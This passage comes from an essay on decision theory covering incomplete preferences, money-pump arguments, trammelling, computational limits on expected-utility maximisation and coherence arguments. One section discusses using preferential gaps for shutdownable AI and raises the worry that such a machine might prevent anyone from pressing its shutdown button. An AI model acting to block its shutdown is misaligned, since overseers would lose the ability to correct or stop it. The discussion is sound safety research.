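Now suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and again she has no preference. If we sweeten the egg by adding a dollar, she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but she still has no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. A large enough sum would presumably give her one. EJT uses these examples to distinguish indifference, which is sensitive to every sweetening, from a preferential gap, which is insensitive to some.

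A common reply to the claim that someone may leave an egg and an album unranked is that she still has to choose one. We could then say that she prefers whichever she reliably takes, or is indifferent if she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. But people also choose arbitrarily when they have a preferential gap, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent. Suppose she picks at random between the egg and the album, and also between the egg with a dollar and the album, but always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would always take the egg with a dollar over the album. So completeness, the assumption that she has no preferential gaps, is substantive even if we look only at what she does.

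One commenter on EJT's post doubted that a very capable AI would toss a coin over something important, since it could think harder to work out which option it valued more. This is right if the agent is merely unsure about the options. But an agent that knows all about both options and still can't rank them may have nothing left to work out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that human values may be incommensurable in this way. They point out that most methods for teaching AI systems what people want give each option a single score, which assumes that people can rank everything.

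### Utility functions that must all agree

A single utility function can't represent the woman's preferences. If we treat her lack of preference as a tie, the egg must have the same utility as the album, and so must the egg with some money added. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the money, and she prefers it with. But two functions can do the job together:

| | First function | Second function |
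|---|---|---|
| Egg and $1,000 | 61 | 41 |
| Egg | 60 | 40 |
| Album | 50 | 50 |

She prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher. Both rank the egg with $1,000 above the egg alone. They order the egg and the album differently, and still do when $1,000 is added to the egg. If each further $1,000 adds one point, it would take more than $10,000 for both functions to rank the egg above the album.

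The same rule works for gambles if we compare expected utilities. A coin toss between the egg and the album scores 55 on the first function and 45 on the second, so she has no preference between the toss and the album either. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that the remaining ones lead to a convex set of expected utilities, one that includes every weighted average of its members. Adding the averages doesn't change her preferences, because if both functions rank one option higher, so does any average of them. The expected utilities in the set can also use different probabilities. Someone who can't put a number on the chance of rain may leave two bets unranked even if money is all she cares about.

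This rule also gives a sensible answer to a puzzle about gambles. Suppose we toss a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will hold the egg and which the album, then tape $1,000 to the left-hand box. Whichever way the coin landed, she has no preference between what the two boxes contain, even counting the $1,000. The puzzle is whether she can therefore reasonably not care which box she gets. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must prefer the left-hand box, because it gives her the same chances of strictly better things. Both of our functions also rank it higher, by 56 to 55 on the first and 46 to 45 on the second.

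### A pump for completeness

Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a bill for $1,000 attached, and B the album. The woman prefers A to A−, but does not rank B against either of them. She starts with A and knows that she will get two offers.

| Offer | Why she might accept |
|---|---|
| Swap A for B | She doesn't prefer A to B |
| Swap B for A− | She doesn't prefer B to A− |

If she accepts both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. EJT traces this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

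The pump works only if she accepts both offers. Her preferences allow her to, but they also allow her to refuse either one. EJT suggests that she follow a policy: if she has turned down some option, she won't later choose anything she likes less than that option. Having given up A, she refuses A− and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred A− to the album.

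EJT argues that the policy can't get her into trouble in a longer series of offers, even if it forbids the option she now wants most. The argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A, and the policy forbids a later option because it is worse than A. Anything worse than that option is also worse than A, so the policy forbids that too. It therefore never makes her take something worse than what it forbids. The only remaining danger is that every option left is worse than A, but she would have foreseen that and kept A.

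The first version of the policy led to bad choices about gambles. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of $50 or $1, and wins $1. If someone then offers her $9 for her $1, the policy requires her to refuse, because she once turned down $10. After a commenter pointed out this kind of case, EJT restricted the policy to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

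### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson wants a pump that *forces* the woman into a loss. According to EJT's summary, he begins with the second offer, when she can choose only between A− and B and doesn't prefer B. Decision-Tree Separability says that options no longer available are irrelevant. If that's right, choosing A− can't be irrational. But swapping A for B and then B for A− is an irrational series of choices, and an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, so it must have been irrational to give up A.

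He concludes from this that whenever the agent can take A or go on to a choice between A− and B, she must take A. He uses this general rule to construct a second money pump, in which an agent with a preferential gap has to accept a loss.

EJT's policy also blocks this pump, because it rules out the first step. The woman remembers that she gave up A, so she won't take A−. Gustafsson can object that the egg, the bill and the album are exactly the same as they would be if A had never been on offer. He can then ask why taking A− is wrong now if it would have been fine in that case.

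I think this question is less damaging here than it was for the agent with Allais preferences. After the coin landed, that agent preferred the certain million but turned it down to stick to its plan. The woman gives up nothing she prefers, because she uses her memory only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open. Someone who thinks the past should never override our present preferences can still let it decide between options that those preferences leave unranked.

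### Committees with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested a different policy, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This also prevents the pump, because the woman keeps A and refuses the album. He described such an agent as a committee of utility maximisers that makes a trade only if every member agrees. Financial markets were one of his main examples. Nobody can pump money out of an efficient market, yet it may have no utility function, because the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

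But an agent that follows this policy can miss a sure gain. Suppose it has A and can swap A for B, then B for A+, a slightly better version of A. It refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it never gets A+.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, conclude from cases like this that agents have a reason to complete their preferences. Wentworth credits Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with changing his mind. Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza and get these utilities from the possible toppings:

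| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

They could agree to give up these vetoes, but that might be unfair to one of them. Suppose they expect to be offered anchovy in place of a mushroom pizza on 10 of the next 40 days, and pepperoni in place of an anchovy pizza on the other 30. If both give up their vetoes, David's total falls from 100 to 90. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability chosen so that they expect to eat as much anchovy as before. Here that probability is one third.

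| Arrangement | David's expected total | John's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 100 | 50 |
| Only John gives up his | 120 | 40 |
| Only David gives up his | 70 | 110 |
| Both give up theirs | 90 | 100 |
| John gives up his, and David has a one-in-three chance of giving up his | 110 | 60 |

Both of them do better with the lottery than by keeping their vetoes, because its net effect is to replace 10 mushroom pizzas with 10 pepperoni ones. Whatever the outcome, the pair then behaves like a single utility maximiser, if we count any remaining disagreement between anchovy and pepperoni as a tie.

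Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a real market without a single utility function would offer the same opportunity, since someone could arrange such contracts and charge a fee. They acknowledge that the argument needs more work. For example, if John and David disagree about how often each offer will come, there may be no odds that both will accept.

EJT replied that the pair lose out because they are short-sighted, not because their preferences are incomplete. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. If the pair know that they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they won't stop at mushroom. They don't need a contract to do this, and they can still leave mushroom and anchovy unranked whenever pepperoni isn't on offer.

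Agents that don't know about the second swap won't know that they missed anything, so EJT thinks the loss gives them no reason to change. He adds that completing their preferences may not help. Suppose an agent that chooses A over B has a 50% chance of missing out on an improved A, and one that chooses B over A has a 50% chance of missing out on an improved B. The agent then has a 50% chance of missing out whichever option it commits to.

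Wentworth answered that an agent can think hard about the future and still not know which offers it will get. John and David are in this position if they know only how often each offer tends to come up. I think Wentworth is right that the Caprice Rule, which compares known series of trades, doesn't cover this case. EJT needed a version of the rule for uncertain offers.

### Petersen's formal version

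Petersen (2023) proposes such a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. It applies to whole plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation it might face. At each point the agent considers the plans its current preferences allow, and picks any that wasn't worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. In the pizza example, this rules out both men keeping their vetoes, because the lottery gives each of them more on average.

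Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss. An agent is *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The two-swap pump can't force the woman with the egg into a sure loss, but without EJT's policy she could still accept one, so she isn't opportunistic.

He proves that his rule makes agents opportunistic, whether they re-evaluate their plans at every step or work backwards from their later choices. For agents that re-evaluate, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For agents that work backwards, the proof doesn't need this assumption, but the rule must refer to earlier points, since the same reasoning without that reference can still end in a loss. An agent that picks a good plan and sticks to it is safe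 by construction.

The theorems don't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences includes a strict preference. But Petersen represents his agents with a set of probability and utility functions and applies each in the usual way, so the proofs don't cover someone with Allais preferences. The proofs show that dropping completeness by itself needn't lead to losses.

An agent that remembers what it turned down might gradually lose the gaps in its preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. After choosing the album over the egg, the woman has to refuse the spoiled egg, A−, just as she would if she had preferred the album all along. In reply to a similar worry, EJT argued that a single refusal leaves her plenty of freedom, because she can still lack a preference between the album and the unspoiled egg. He accepts that after enough different choices she would have to act as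 if her preferences were complete, although she might take a very long time to reach that point or never reach it.

Petersen thinks nothing worrying has happened if the agent knows what choices it will face. For example, a mule might be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. That doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

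The agent may also discover choices that it hadn't imagined. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if these choices contain no new outcomes. If they do contain new outcomes, trammelling can occur only to a limited extent. Suppose the options are several eggs and several albums, with different sums of money attached. The woman can rank the eggs against each other and the albums against each other, but she can't rank any egg against any album. However many choices she has made, she can still pick freely between the best egg and the best album.

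### What an observer would see

Some readers think these distinctions are irrelevant because expected-utility theory is about behaviour. Charlie Steiner, commenting on EJT's post, distinguished how an agent represents its preferences from what it seems to be doing. The woman may have incomplete preferences and a memory, but if we watch her for long enough, or if she has already considered the options herself, she'll look like someone with complete preferences. Lucius Bushnaq went further, arguing that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so it doesn't matter whether an agent looks up its preferences in a database or makes up its mind as it goes along. On his view, an agent's preferences are complete if one utility function fits what it does.

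The pizza totals give this reply some support. If we count David's total twice and John's once, the lottery scores 2 × 110 + 60 = 280, and no other arrangement scores higher. If we count John's total three times and David's once, the best arrangement is the one in which only David gives up his veto. In general, if lotteries between policies are available, any policy that no other policy beats on every utility function maximises some weighted average of those functions. So for those 40 days, an observer could describe John and David as a single utility maximiser with fixed weights.

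EJT answered that we can't treat agents purely as black boxes when arguing from dominated strategies, because such arguments are supposed to predict that an agent will *change* its behaviour to avoid losses. We should expect his ice-cream trader to stop trading in circles if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades, and its trades so far look the same in both cases.

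Once we have specified what an agent's preferences are about, we can find gaps in them without looking inside the agent. We can offer the woman a choice between the egg and the album, then make the egg option slightly better and see whether that makes a difference. Economists have begun to develop more rigorous versions of this test. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose ways of measuring how incomplete someone's preferences are, and describe how incompleteness would show up in a simple choice of investments. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that the total number of times each option was chosen can be enough to refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. Their test needs a factor that is unrelated to what people want but may still affect what they choose, and the order of names on a ballot would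 be a natural candidate. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

Much of the exchange between EJT and Bushnaq is about what "complete preferences" means. Bushnaq calls an agent's preferences complete if one utility function fits its behaviour, while EJT also requires the agent to pass the sweetening test. They could therefore agree about everything the woman will do after turning down the egg and still disagree about whether to call her preferences complete.

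They would have more to disagree about before she chooses. Bushnaq can find a utility function that fits her once she has taken the album, but he would have found a different one if she had taken the egg. We couldn't have used either function to predict her choice. This is a milder form of the problem with Shah's twitching robot, since we have to see some of the behaviour before we can write the function down. If we offered the same choice to a hundred people just like her, we'd expect some to take the egg and others the album, and adding $1,000 to the egg needn't change the proportions. We can represent that pattern with a set of utility functions for eggs, albums and money, but not with a single one.

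The dispute also matters in practice for AI safety, because EJT hopes to use preferential gaps to build machines that let people shut them down. A machine with a gap between being shut down early and carrying on might have no reason to resist or seek shutdown, even if one of the two outcomes became slightly more attractive. One critic of Petersen's post objected that under his rule the machine still completes its preferences, only at the start instead of later. It might then pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and stop anyone from pressing it, even though its original preferences were incomplete.

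The critic admitted that he didn't know how to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, so he might have missed something. But he is right that proving a machine can avoid losses doesn't show that it will leave the shutdown button alone. EJT also concedes that a machine may have no preference against losing the gaps in its preferences. If it came to prefer the egg to the album, it would choose the egg, and its old preferences give it no reason to avoid this. EJT called this a serious limitation and suggested training such machines to value keeping their preferences as they are, though he wouldn't want to rely on it.

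## Limited computation and agents without a stored utility function

EJT's policy and Petersen's rule both suit an agent that can look ahead and compare whole plans, each covering every situation the agent might reach. No physical agent can look far ahead this way, because even a short series of choices allows an enormous number of plans.

Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices, with an observation that has two possible results between each choice and the next. The agent has seen nothing at its first choice, one of two possible results at its second, one of four possible pairs of results at its third, and so on. A plan therefore has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 situations. The agent could choose yes or no in each, so the number of plans is 2 to the power of 1,048,575, which has 315,653 digits.

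Counting plans overstates the work, because the agent can start from the last choice and work backwards, discarding the worse option each time. But it still has to consider about 367 billion combinations of earlier choices and observations, which would take more than 11,000 years at one per second.

Completeness leads to similar numbers. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, imagine a shopper choosing among the 1,024 possible combinations of ten goods. They write that ranking these baskets could take up to 102,247,563 comparisons, but that figure is the number of ways to rank ten items when ties are allowed. Comparing every pair of baskets takes 523,776 comparisons, and a shopper with transitive preferences could sort them with fewer than 10,000. The objection still holds, because each extra good doubles the number of baskets. Forty goods make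 over a trillion baskets, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods.

### Good enough, in a small world

Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). His agent sets a standard, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. Someone selling a house decides what price would satisfy her and sells to the first buyer who offers it, without ranking all the offers she might have received. She raises her standard if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. Simon later called this satisficing.

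Accepting the first option that is good enough can also maximize expected utility. Suppose the seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from £200,000 to £300,000, and each week of waiting costs her £2,000. If she values every pound equally, she should accept the first offer of at least £280,000. The next offer has a 20% chance of beating that figure, and would beat it by £10,000 on average if it did, so waiting another week gains her £2,000 on average, the same as it costs.

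To work this out, though, she has to know the range of offers, whereas Simon's seller needs only a first guess and a willingness to revise it. If Simon's seller guesses £220,000, she will probably sell to the first buyer, for £260,000 on average, and never learn that she could have got about £290,000 by waiting a few weeks.

Savage made his own theory less demanding by restricting it to what he called small worlds. He contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap" with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require us to plan our whole lives before doing anything, which he thought ridiculous, so we have to isolate a small problem and apply the theory to that. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is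 either good or rotten, and there are six possible results, such as a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash. That makes only 36 ways of assigning a result to each state, and a cook could plausibly rank them all.

However, the theory doesn't specify which small world to use, and Savage thought this was a matter of judgement and experience. A cook who forgets that the shop is closed may care too little about wasting an egg. She may also be consistent within her decisions about eggs and within her decisions about saving time, but make trade-offs in one problem that contradict those she makes in the other. If she treats the choice of a small world as another decision, she needs another small world for that, and Bossaerts and colleagues warn that this could easily lead to an infinite regress.

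### The price of thinking

Resource rationality, a theory that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, treats thinking as one of the costs of a decision. It compares the procedures an agent could use to decide and recommends the one with the highest

expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the procedure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how researchers have used this idea to explain apparent irrationality. For example, a habit like buying the same coffee every week may be a good way to save the effort of planning, and people may overestimate how common extreme events are because they sensibly spend their limited thinking time on the events that matter most.

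A packing problem from Bossaerts and colleagues illustrates how a rule of thumb can beat a full calculation. Suppose a market trader has ten crates and a van that can carry 265 kg.

| Crate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (£) | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight (kg) | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

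The crates are in order of value per kilogram. A simple rule is to go down the list and load every crate that still fits. Following this rule, she loads A, B, C, D and E, which are worth £322 and weigh 223 kg. None of the others fits, although crate I is just one kilogram too heavy. The best load is B, E and H, which weigh exactly 265 kg and are worth £375.

A more careful version of the rule is to fill the van ten times, starting with a different crate each time and adding the rest by value per kilogram. The best result starts with G and is worth £367. Suppose filling the van on paper takes a minute, checking one of the 1,024 possible combinations takes ten seconds, and her time is worth £20 an hour.

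| Procedure | Value of the load | Time | Cost of the time | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | £322 | 1 minute | £0.33 | £321.67 |
| Careful rule | £367 | 10 minutes | £3.33 | £363.67 |
| Check every combination | £375 | 171 minutes | £56.89 | £318.11 |

Checking every possible load finds the best one but gives the worst net result. The careful rule gives the best net result because it finds almost all the value in a small fraction of the time.

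### The regress of pricing thought

The trader couldn't have filled in this table without trying all three procedures, which would have taken longer than any one of them. If she has to decide how long to think, she should presumably also decide how long to think about that decision, and so on without end.

A defender can reply that the trader doesn't have to compare the procedures herself. A researcher can test them on thousands of loads and see which does best on average. The trader can also learn from experience that ten minutes of planning is worthwhile and three hours isn't. The regress ends when she acts on a habit without first calculating whether to have it.

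This reply shows how someone can come to have a good procedure, but not that she has the best one. People sometimes add that evolution has found the best procedures. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues object that finding good procedures may itself be too hard a problem for evolution to solve. A safer claim is that people's procedures are good for the problems they usually meet.

To test resource rationality, we have to decide how much the agent's time and effort are worth before looking at the behaviour, just as we have to fix the outcomes. Otherwise we could excuse any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much thought. In the trader's case, checking every combination gains £8 over the careful rule and takes about 161 minutes longer, so it is worthwhile only if her time is worth less than about £3 an hour. If we offer her other work at a higher rate and she still checks every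 combination, the theory is wrong about her. We could also raise the value of the crates and see whether she plans for longer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that assuming people have a limited capacity to think will help AI systems learn what people want. A system could then treat a choice made after long thought as better evidence of someone's preferences than a snap decision, and recognise a goal even from a failed plan. They note that most work of this kind keeps the utility function and adds a penalty for computation, so it revises expected-utility theory instead of abandoning it.

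### When shortcuts show in behaviour

Nobody can consider 367 billion situations, which counts against the mechanism claim, that agents compute expected utilities internally. It doesn't count against the as-if claim if people reach the right choices some other way, as Friedman's billiard player does.

But the trader's simple rule predictably produces the wrong choice. If someone takes away crate A, she loads B, C, D, E and I, which are worth £350, or £28 more than the load she chooses when A is available. She could have chosen the £350 load all along, and she wants more money, so no utility function for money fits her choices. The time she needs to think doesn't explain this either, because both loads take about a minute to work out. Saving time may explain why she uses the rule, but the rule still leads her to a load that she would reject if she saw the two side by side.

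People also do worse on such problems as the problems get harder. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, people had five minutes to find the best combination of items from a set of 10 to 12. A problem's difficulty was the number of items a person had to choose correctly before the simple rule would complete the solution. The trader's problem scores 3. About 77% of people solved problems that scored 0, but only about 7% solved those that scored 4. People put more effort into harder problems, as resource rationality predicts, but they almost never used the full five minutes.

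Packing problems like this one are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large example in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that the as-if defence is a "false defense". Someone whose choices always matched the answers to an intractable problem would have solved that problem, whatever went on in her head. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, considered five interpretations of "as if" and found that none avoids the difficulty.

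Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that heuristics can't explain how people compute something intractable. So it doesn't help to answer the objection by saying that people use heuristics to maximise expected utility. The trader's rule gives £322 where maximisation gives £375, so we should revise our theory of *what* she computes instead of treating the rule as her way of maximising.

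A defender can still restrict the as-if claim to easier problems, such as choosing between two jars of coffee, where computation is no obstacle. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how often everyday decisions are that hard.

The difficulty is more serious for someone making many related choices. Camara (2021) proves in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that agents who satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and can always choose in a reasonable amount of time must behave as if they split large decisions into smaller ones, which economists call choice bracketing. For example, an investor who cares about her total income from many assets can't judge each asset on its own if she dislikes risk, since shares in an umbrella company are safer alongside shares in an ice-cream company. The calculation becomes manageable if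 her utility is a sum of separate utilities, one for the income from each asset. But a utility function for total income can be such a sum only if it is a straight line, so she must be indifferent to risk.

Camara's result is less strict when the choices aren't interchangeable. A consumer can plan her sunscreen and winter coat separately for each place she might live, and then choose where to live. This way she can consider some connections between her choices, as long as there aren't too many.

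If an agent's aims don't divide up like this, it may have to choose between satisfying the axioms and getting good results. Camara proves that, for many aims, no tractable method of choosing that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result, however small. But some tractable methods that violate the axioms can guarantee, say, half. This affects the normative claim as well as the as-if claim, because an agent with limited time may do better by its own standards if it violates the axioms. Savage could reply that the axioms are an ideal for agents without such limits, but they would then be a poor guide for agents that have them.

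Camara's proofs rely on widely believed but unproven conjectures about which problems are hard, and they concern guarantees that hold even in the worst case. An earlier result by Federico Echenique and colleagues, about consumer choice without risk, contrasts with Camara's. They showed that if any preferences can explain a finite record of someone's purchases, then some tractable preferences can too. So we can't expect to learn from such a record that the buyer was doing something computationally impossible.

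### Demski's button

The objections so far concern the work of finding the best option. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) questions whether an agent needs a utility function at all. It argues against a view Demski calls "reductive utility", which combines three assumptions. The first is that the agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the world, down to quarks or whatever else the world is made of. The second is that a utility function assigns a number to each of these worlds. The third is that this function is computable, meaning that some program can take any world and any margin of error, output a number within that margin of the world's utility, and stop.

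Demski's example is an agent with a button that it can press on any day. It gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and 0 on every other day. A program can search the string for a 1 and print 10 if it finds one, but if the string is all zeros, the search never ends. No program can correctly compute the utility of every world, because it would have to print −10 for the all-zero string after reading some finite number of zeros, and it would then give the same answer for a world in which the agent presses the button on the following day.

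So this simple preference has no computable utility function. A believer in reductive utility could reject the preference as defective. Demski instead keeps the preference and gives up the utility function. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, an agent can assign expected values directly to propositions such as "I never press the button", without first giving a utility to every complete world. The agent only has to keep these values consistent with one another, so that the value of a proposition is the average of the values of its cases, weighted by their probabilities.

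Suppose the agent initially believes it will press the button on day 1 with probability 1/4, on day 2 with probability 1/8, on day 3 with probability 1/16, and so on, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that it never will. Its expected utility is 0. If it has not pressed the button after one day, the chance that it ever will falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to −3.3. After two days without a press the expected utility is −6, and after three it is −7.8. The agent can calculate each of these numbers easily, although no program can compute the utility of every complete world. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

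Keeping *every* value consistent would be too much work for a real agent. In the earlier picnic example, "Alder or Buckeye" should be worth 8.5. Someone with a vague memory of lovely picnics might at first value it at 9.5. Thinking about the two parks would lower her valuation, but until then she might pay too much for a ticket to a picnic in one of them.

Demski therefore prefers to base his view on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that we haven't yet proved or disproved. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that a logical inductor sets a price for each statement, as if it were a share, and revises the prices as proofs arrive. The prices only have to be good enough that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits. Demski wants an agent's expected values to meet a similar standard.

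This doesn't solve every problem with the button. If waiting has some benefit, an agent of this kind might put off the press forever while always believing it will press the button eventually. Demski accepts this. The agent's beliefs would be coherent, but we might strongly object to its behavior, and he regards how to correct it as a problem for AI alignment.

Demski's argument counts against the version of the mechanism claim in which the agent stores a utility function for complete worlds. He considers his view conservative and close to ordinary expected-utility theory. If his agent's values are fully consistent, its preferences satisfy Jeffrey's axioms, so the as-if claim is true of it. An observer could notice exceptions like the overpriced picnic, but they should become rarer as the agent thinks more.

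### Objections to Demski

Several readers doubted that the button shows we should give up utility functions. A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that an agent shouldn't have to rewrite its preferences whenever physicists discover a new particle, but argued that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory isn't sufficient to avoid this, because it doesn't explain what language the agent's propositions are in or how the agent should revise the values it assigns them as it learns. The reviewer also argued that the theory isn't necessary, because other theories can deal with changes in physics while keeping a utility function.

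The reviewer also showed that expected values can be as hard to compute as utilities. Suppose we create a random computer program by tossing coins, run it one step a day, and press the button on the day it finishes. We can easily simulate any given day. But the probability that we *ever* press the button is the probability that a random program eventually finishes. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Demski's calculation was therefore easy only because the probabilities were convenient. A logical inductor could keep making better guesses, but the reviewer wasn't convinced that this would be enough.

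Another reader suggested using just two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed". The utility function is then trivial to compute, and the hard part is finding the probabilities, which Demski's agent has to do anyway. Demski replied that the agent never observes "never pressed", only what happens each day, and that agents don't imagine complete worlds, since we can always add another detail. The reader's proposal seems closer to Demski's view than to reductive utility, because it gives values to coarse events instead of complete descriptions. Demski later admitted that he had presented a false choice by combining separate points about beliefs, utilities and computability to make the contrast clearer.

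Some readers tested the textbook theory and Jeffrey's by introspection. One said that he imagines what might happen, judges how likely and how good each result would be, and combines the two judgments, which fits the textbook theory better. Ben Pace, deciding between a video game, work and the piano, found that he pictured each activity without a separate step of rating it. These reports are at most evidence about the mechanism claim, because both men could make the same choices.

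A commenter also pointed out that we often choose without evaluating the final result. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the pavement picks it up before deciding what to spend it on. Demski agreed, but explained why reductive utility can still seem tempting. A Go program such as AlphaGo quickly estimates how good a position is, but it learns to do so from the results of finished games. We might therefore think an agent must be able to evaluate complete outcomes, even if it rarely does so.

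### Agents that predict

Levine contrasts the utility maximiser with the "active predictor", a model of agents from theoretical neuroscience. The utility maximiser updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes's theorem and searches all its possible futures for the best policy. Levine sees the computation this would take as a serious drawback. The active predictor considers only a limited set of simple beliefs and adopts whichever is closest to the exact Bayesian answer. Instead of a utility function, it has a goal distribution, which gives a high probability to the observations the agent wants.

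Suppose a creature's goal distribution assigns probability 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. In this model, an observation's surprise is −log of its probability, so warmth scores 0.11 and cold scores 2.30. If the creature would feel warm 95% of the time with a coat and 50% of the time without one, its expected surprise is 0.22 with the coat and 1.20 without. It therefore puts on the coat to make the warmth it "predicts" more likely.

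So far, the creature is equivalent to an expected-utility maximiser. If we define the utility of an observation as the logarithm of its goal probability, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. So we can't tell from its choice of a coat whether it stores a utility function or a goal distribution.

The simplified beliefs of an agent with limited computation can change its choices. If the agent can only represent the fortunes of an umbrella company and an ice-cream company as unrelated, it won't see that holding shares in one makes shares in the other safer, so it will choose differently from an agent with exact beliefs.

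The active predictor also values information directly. A utility maximiser that cares only about results seeks information only if it might improve a later choice, and working that out requires planning. Levine describes the predictor's direct interest in learning as a substitute that takes less computation than planning.

This interest can conflict with the axioms. Suppose the creature likes seeing red and green balls equally. It knows that one box contains a red ball and that another contains a ball equally likely to be red or green. Opening the second box gives it log 2, or about 0.69, units of information, and opening the first gives it none, so it prefers the second. If the only outcomes are "sees red" and "sees green", both boxes have the same expected utility and the preference violates independence, like that of the mother who wanted to toss a coin for the treat. The as-if claim is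 then false of this creature.

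## Whether real agents are pushed towards coherence

The creature that prefers the uncertain box violates independence, but this does it no harm if opening boxes uses no resources. If every look uses energy, a creature that can learn might notice the waste and stop, and one that can't might lose out to competitors. According to the tendency claim, pressures like these push capable agents towards fitting expected-utility theory.

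### Mistakes that we could predict

Yudkowsky gives the most careful version of the claim in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He concedes that no physical agent can be perfectly consistent. Suppose we ask an agent how likely a mathematical statement A is to be true, and it answers 40%. We then ask how likely it is that A and B are both true, where B is a lemma that makes A easy to prove. The agent answers 60%, because hearing about B suggested a proof. A and B can't be more likely to both be true than A is to be true, so anyone who recorded both answers can see that they are inconsistent.

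Yudkowsky therefore claims only that we won't be able to predict any large mistake of this kind in advance, since a much more capable agent could predict it too. Any waste large enough for us to care about is also worth fixing. The agent can notice the waste without knowing any theorems or thinking of itself as irrational, just as someone who has spent $150 on taxis and ended up where she started can see that she is $150 poorer. If the agent doesn't notice, its programmers may, and training that rewards good results will tend to remove the wasteful behavior even if nobody notices it.

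Arbital lists several ways in which this argument could fail. Some inconsistencies may be so harmless that removing them isn't worth even a little computation. Some training method might make an agent very capable while leaving one kind of inconsistency in place. Someone might get a powerful system by running a fixed algorithm on a huge amount of hardware, and prevent it from modifying itself. There may also be a better theory than expected utility that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky has given a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong and general pressure to perform well. He also advises against any AI safety plan that depends on advanced agents being coherent, unless the plan has other safeguards.

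The argument's last step goes from "we can't predict any mistakes" to "we should treat the agent as coherent". Arbital acknowledges that this is an assumption but finds no relevant case where it would fail. The woman who can't rank the egg against the album seems to be such a case. She can avoid every sure loss, so we can't predict any mistake, but no single utility function predicts which she will take.

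### A force of unknown strength

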